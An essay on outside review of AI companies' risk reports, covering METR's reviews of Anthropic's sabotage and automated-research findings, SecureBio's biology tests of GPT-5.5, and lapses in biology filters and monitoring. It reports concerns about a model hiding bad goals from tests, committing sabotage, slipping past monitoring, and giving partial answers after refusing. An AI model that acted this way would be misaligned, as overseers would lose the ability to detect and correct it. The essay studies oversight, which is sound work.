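Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review only when a model is past the threshold for automated AI research and the public copy of the risk report is "significantly redacted". Section 3.6 defines this as removing information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would need to judge the company's conclusion. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this definition. Employees who have read the full text can also raise concerns.

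The definition covers only text that Anthropic has cut, so a report with no redactions can still lack the evidence behind its conclusions if the writers never included it. The other condition depends on Anthropic's own view of whether a model has crossed the research threshold, which is one of the judgements an outsider would most want to check.

The Trust can get around both conditions. According to Anthropic's record of policy changes, the Trust has been able to request a review of a risk report since 29 April 2026. Under the current wording it can request a review of particular sections, so it could ask for a review of the biology chapters alone. The review may be private, though, so the public might never read the findings. The Next Web and Mowshowitz both noted that the Trust had not requested a review of the August risk report when the report came out. Mowshowitz thought it should at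 least request one next time.

A reviewer must know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, and must have reasons to be candid. Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The criteria don't mention biology, but Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers by expertise, so a biosecurity group could review the weapons chapters.

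Anthropic sends the reviewer the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The chief executive will usually have approved the report by the time the comments arrive. Anthropic says it would like reviews to finish before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

The reviewer comments on whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is and how the company could reduce the risk. They also judge whether the redactions fairly balance the company's interests with the public's, and whether any redaction is material to their disagreements with the report.

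This last question misses an important case, in which the redacted passages lead the reviewer to agree. Suppose a reviewer who reads the public copy thinks the verdict is 60% likely to be right, and the redacted passages raise that to 95%. No redaction can be material to a disagreement, because there isn't one, yet the public can't see the evidence that persuaded the reviewer. It would be more useful to ask how far the redacted passages moved the reviewer in either direction.

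### METR's review of the sabotage report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) answers that question for a February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, meaning act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and a draft of an internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. The current policy would not have required this review, because Anthropic had placed Opus 4.6 below its threshold for automated research.

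METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it was less satisfied with the reasoning. It was uncertain about one of the four general claims Anthropic's case depended on, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR also said it would have been less confident in the overall verdict if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, so its agreement was based partly on something any reader could have observed.

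The public copy had five redactions, four of which Anthropic attributed to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought these labels were mostly accurate, but said that one of the four intellectual property passages was only commercially sensitive and that the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. METR thought publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although the company could have released some information from one of them with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly affect METR's conclusions.

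Anthropic's private answers led METR to drop three criticisms and downgrade a fourth, which concerned an automatic scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic supplied more results from the scan and disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Staff had done a basic check of those tasks by hand, which reassured METR considerably.

Other answers made METR more cautious. Anthropic said that one published experiment, on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to suspect uncaught mistakes in the other experiments. Private details about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 also made METR less reassured by the previous model's good behaviour. The extra information changed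 METR's view on several points, in both directions, but did not change its overall verdict.

Anthropic checked METR's review before publication under a non-disclosure agreement. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training, and says none of its major conclusions depended on the missing detail. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review, which would bias the public record if it used that power against critical reviewers. But METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so readers could have noticed if none appeared. METR wants future agreements to let a company request redactions but not block publication.

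For an earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted versions of its draft. A reviewer with both versions can measure the effect of the redactions by recording a verdict on the redacted one, then reading the full one and reporting what changed.

### METR's review of the automated research section

METR was more critical of a section in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with this conclusion based on the evidence Anthropic presented alone. It accepted the conclusion because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated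 any important field.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what the unpublished material showed about that claim.

Five of the 16 at first gave answers that implied a higher risk, which Anthropic disclosed in its system card. Staff then asked those five to clarify their answers. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people thought the model had less than a 50% chance of meeting the threshold, some of them only after a follow-up, and that one had not answered.

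METR also received the questionnaire. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have been the same whether all fifteen respondents thought the chance was 2% or 45%. METR considered this range far too wide to support a verdict of "very low". It also thought the survey's title and wording might have nudged employees towards answers that made the model look less capable.

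This is the clearest case in which an outside reviewer saw more evidence than the public and found a published claim less convincing. The section summarised evidence that Anthropic had kept internal. No redaction hid the problem, and Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in the section. METR found the summaries otherwise broadly consistent with the private evidence, some of which, such as examples of the model's mistakes, pointed towards a lower risk.

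METR wrote two versions of each review, one of Anthropic's original text and one that took account of the company's revisions.

| | Sabotage report | Automated research section |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished material METR used | Full text, draft internal critique, answers to questions | Supplementary document, survey questions, answers to questions, material from the earlier review |
| Redactions to assess | Five, with little effect on the verdict | None |
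| Anthropic's conclusion | METR agreed | METR agreed |
| Anthropic's argument | Several weak claims | Inadequate to establish the conclusion |
| Criticisms removed in the updated version | Two significant, six minor, and one that private answers had already resolved | One significant, one minor |

METR recommends the original version of each review because it covers the document as METR first received it. In the updated research review, METR has no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, since it assumes the company will correct the survey result. Readers of that version learn about the mistake only in a footnote or the appendix. The two versions also show that Anthropic revised the sabotage report in response to METR's comments.

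METR did not review the two chapters on chemical and biological weapons, and says it lacks expertise in that field. Its agreement about sabotage and research is therefore no evidence that Anthropic is right about biology. Anthropic's biology verdicts also depend on the opinions of small groups, and the published summaries rarely include the exact questions, the possible answers or any follow-up. The survey suggests that a biology reviewer should ask for these. The policy centre GovAI welcomed the risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

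### What readers of the public biology evidence conclude

People without private access have also agreed with Anthropic about biology. Mowshowitz, for example, had only the public card for version 5.2 when he agreed that the model fell short of CB-2. The public evidence on Mythos 5.1 supports the same decision, but three features of that evidence should make a reader less confident.

The verdict depends on very few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, and only three rated the model's help with chemistry. If one in five experts would notice a particular danger, a panel of three has a 51% chance of missing it, compared with 11% for a panel of ten. Automated tests could catch some of what a small panel misses, but by September Anthropic had apparently added none for novel weapons since introducing the RNA design task in May.

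The elicitation on that RNA task may also have been weak. Each attempt had a budget of a million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, which costs about $50 at Fable 5.1's price. The human participants had two to three hours, which would cost $300 to $750 at $150 to $250 an hour. Models often do better on hard problems with a larger budget, so Mythos 5.1 might have scored higher if its budget had matched the cost of the participants' time. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the scores at several budgets.

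Anthropic also disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, though it gave outside testers a near-final version of the model to assess some other risks, such as its ability to act on its own. An assessor with full access could have counted the experts, read their notes and seen whether a larger budget changed the scores.

These readers and METR each agreed with a verdict while doubting some of the evidence for it. This suggests that private access would not usually overturn a conclusion, but only weakly, because the two groups looked at different subjects. A proper comparison would need two people to judge the same biology evidence, one with the private material and one without.

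Outside reviewers would also need to use the same threshold as Anthropic. The Next Web points out that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers until the company rewrote it in May. Mowshowitz considers the new focus on replacing scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that. In the August report, Anthropic said its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift, so a reviewer applying the old wording to the same evidence might have reached the opposite conclusion.

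### What SecureBio found

SecureBio is better placed than METR to judge biology, and it has written a report on one of Anthropic's recent risk reports. A second-hand description cites SecureBio's report in support of a fuller kind of review, in which an assessor receives all the non-public data behind a verdict, asks follow-up questions and then publishes a conclusion. The description does not give SecureBio's own verdict or say whether private material affected it, so this case is not evidence for or against Anthropic here.

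SecureBio's work on OpenAI's models is easier to assess. SecureBio (2026) tested two unfinished versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off. It ran four sets of questions on the later version.

| Test | Subject | Score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Essential laboratory methods | 56.2% | None |
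| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on selected human pathogens | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Bio | Very rare expert knowledge | 53.2% | 4.9% |

The model outscored every human expert on all four tests, except for one person who had answered only two World Class Bio questions in their own field. The comparison is imprecise because the experts often took only part of a test, but differences in the difficulty of the questions they answered would not easily explain a lead over nearly every expert.

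Three SecureBio scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, also spent about 22 hours talking with the two versions. One scientist gave the later version a set of samples and a research aim and asked it what experiments to do. Its proposals largely matched an already completed but unpublished follow-up study. The model also misread some papers and defended the mistakes until someone pointed them out.

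The unpublished study is a reason for caution about the companies' finding that models are poor at new ideas, because a model that is weak at inventing a project may still be quite strong at designing one that somebody else has thought of. However, the study is a single example, and the scientist had already supplied the aim, which is often the hardest part. It doesn't contradict the two pandemic experts who tested GPT-6.2 for OpenAI, since they were looking for new threats and SecureBio's scientist was planning ordinary research.

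OpenAI turned off the separate filters for SecureBio's tests, but the model itself could still refuse. It refused so often in two of the scientists' specialities that they could not find out how much it knew, and frequent refusals also made the results of a protein design test hard to interpret. SecureBio later received a variant of GPT-6.2 without biological safeguards. A tester with access to such a variant could reasonably reach a more worrying conclusion about the same underlying model.

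The model also sometimes gave part of an answer after saying it would not help, so a company that reported only the refusal rate would make the safeguards look stronger than they were. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards, and said it was uncertain whether one could.

SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.5's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". It did not place the model at any of OpenAI's levels, including Critical, so its conclusion neither confirms nor contradicts a company rating. SecureBio ran its own tests and did not describe reviewing OpenAI's internal risk analysis, whereas METR mainly examined a company's reasoning. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on independent testing, which is likewise not an outside assessment of the company's whole case.

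Agreement between SecureBio and a company is also weaker evidence when both use the same test. SecureBio helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the three public benchmarks that Ho and Berg found most often in companies' biology results. If the test misses an important skill, both sets of results will miss it. SecureBio's conversations are more informative here because its scientists could follow up on anything that surprised them.

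### A failure missing from the full report

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its models for known biological weapons as very low. In August it retroactively changed that rating to low because of the eleven-month gap in the biology filters on its contractor platforms. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report, calls the change "quiet".

This is the closest any biology case comes to a before-and-after test of a changed judgement, because the same company rated the same risk twice and explained the difference. But the new evidence did not come from a redacted passage. The Next Web reports that Anthropic admitted it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" in February, so a reviewer with the complete February text would have found nothing about this gap.

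The underlying records might not have helped much either. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging of suspicious messages. A reviewer who asked for a list of flagged conversations from these platforms would have received an empty one, and might have concluded that nobody was misusing the models. To find out what had happened, the reviewer would have had to go back to the raw transcripts.

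Anthropic raised the rating even though it thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk. The rating also covers what an attacker could have done, while the company's search of the transcripts shows only what contractors did. Outside vendors hired and vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026.

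An outside tip in April revealed a second failure. A few contractors had gained access to models beyond their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which was available to them without the biology filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The company now believes it is more likely to have other problems of this kind that it doesn't know about.

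Mowshowitz gives a similar example from outside biology. During one of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and the company noticed only during a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. He therefore doubts Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model.

People with full access can also disagree about what the evidence means. In its review of the August report, Claude disclosed that a decision to raise a different rating, for misalignment, "was genuinely contested inside the company". Senior people argued on both sides, according to The Next Web. An outside reviewer who reads everything therefore adds one more informed opinion, and two such reviewers might disagree.

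A reviewer is more likely to find an unknown gap by asking what a safeguard covers than by asking to see what a company has written. METR learned this way that a scan had missed 4% of training tasks. In biology, a reviewer could ask which routes give anyone access to a model and whether the filters run on all of them. Anthropic would probably have given the wrong answer in good faith in February, so the reviewer would also need permission to test each route.
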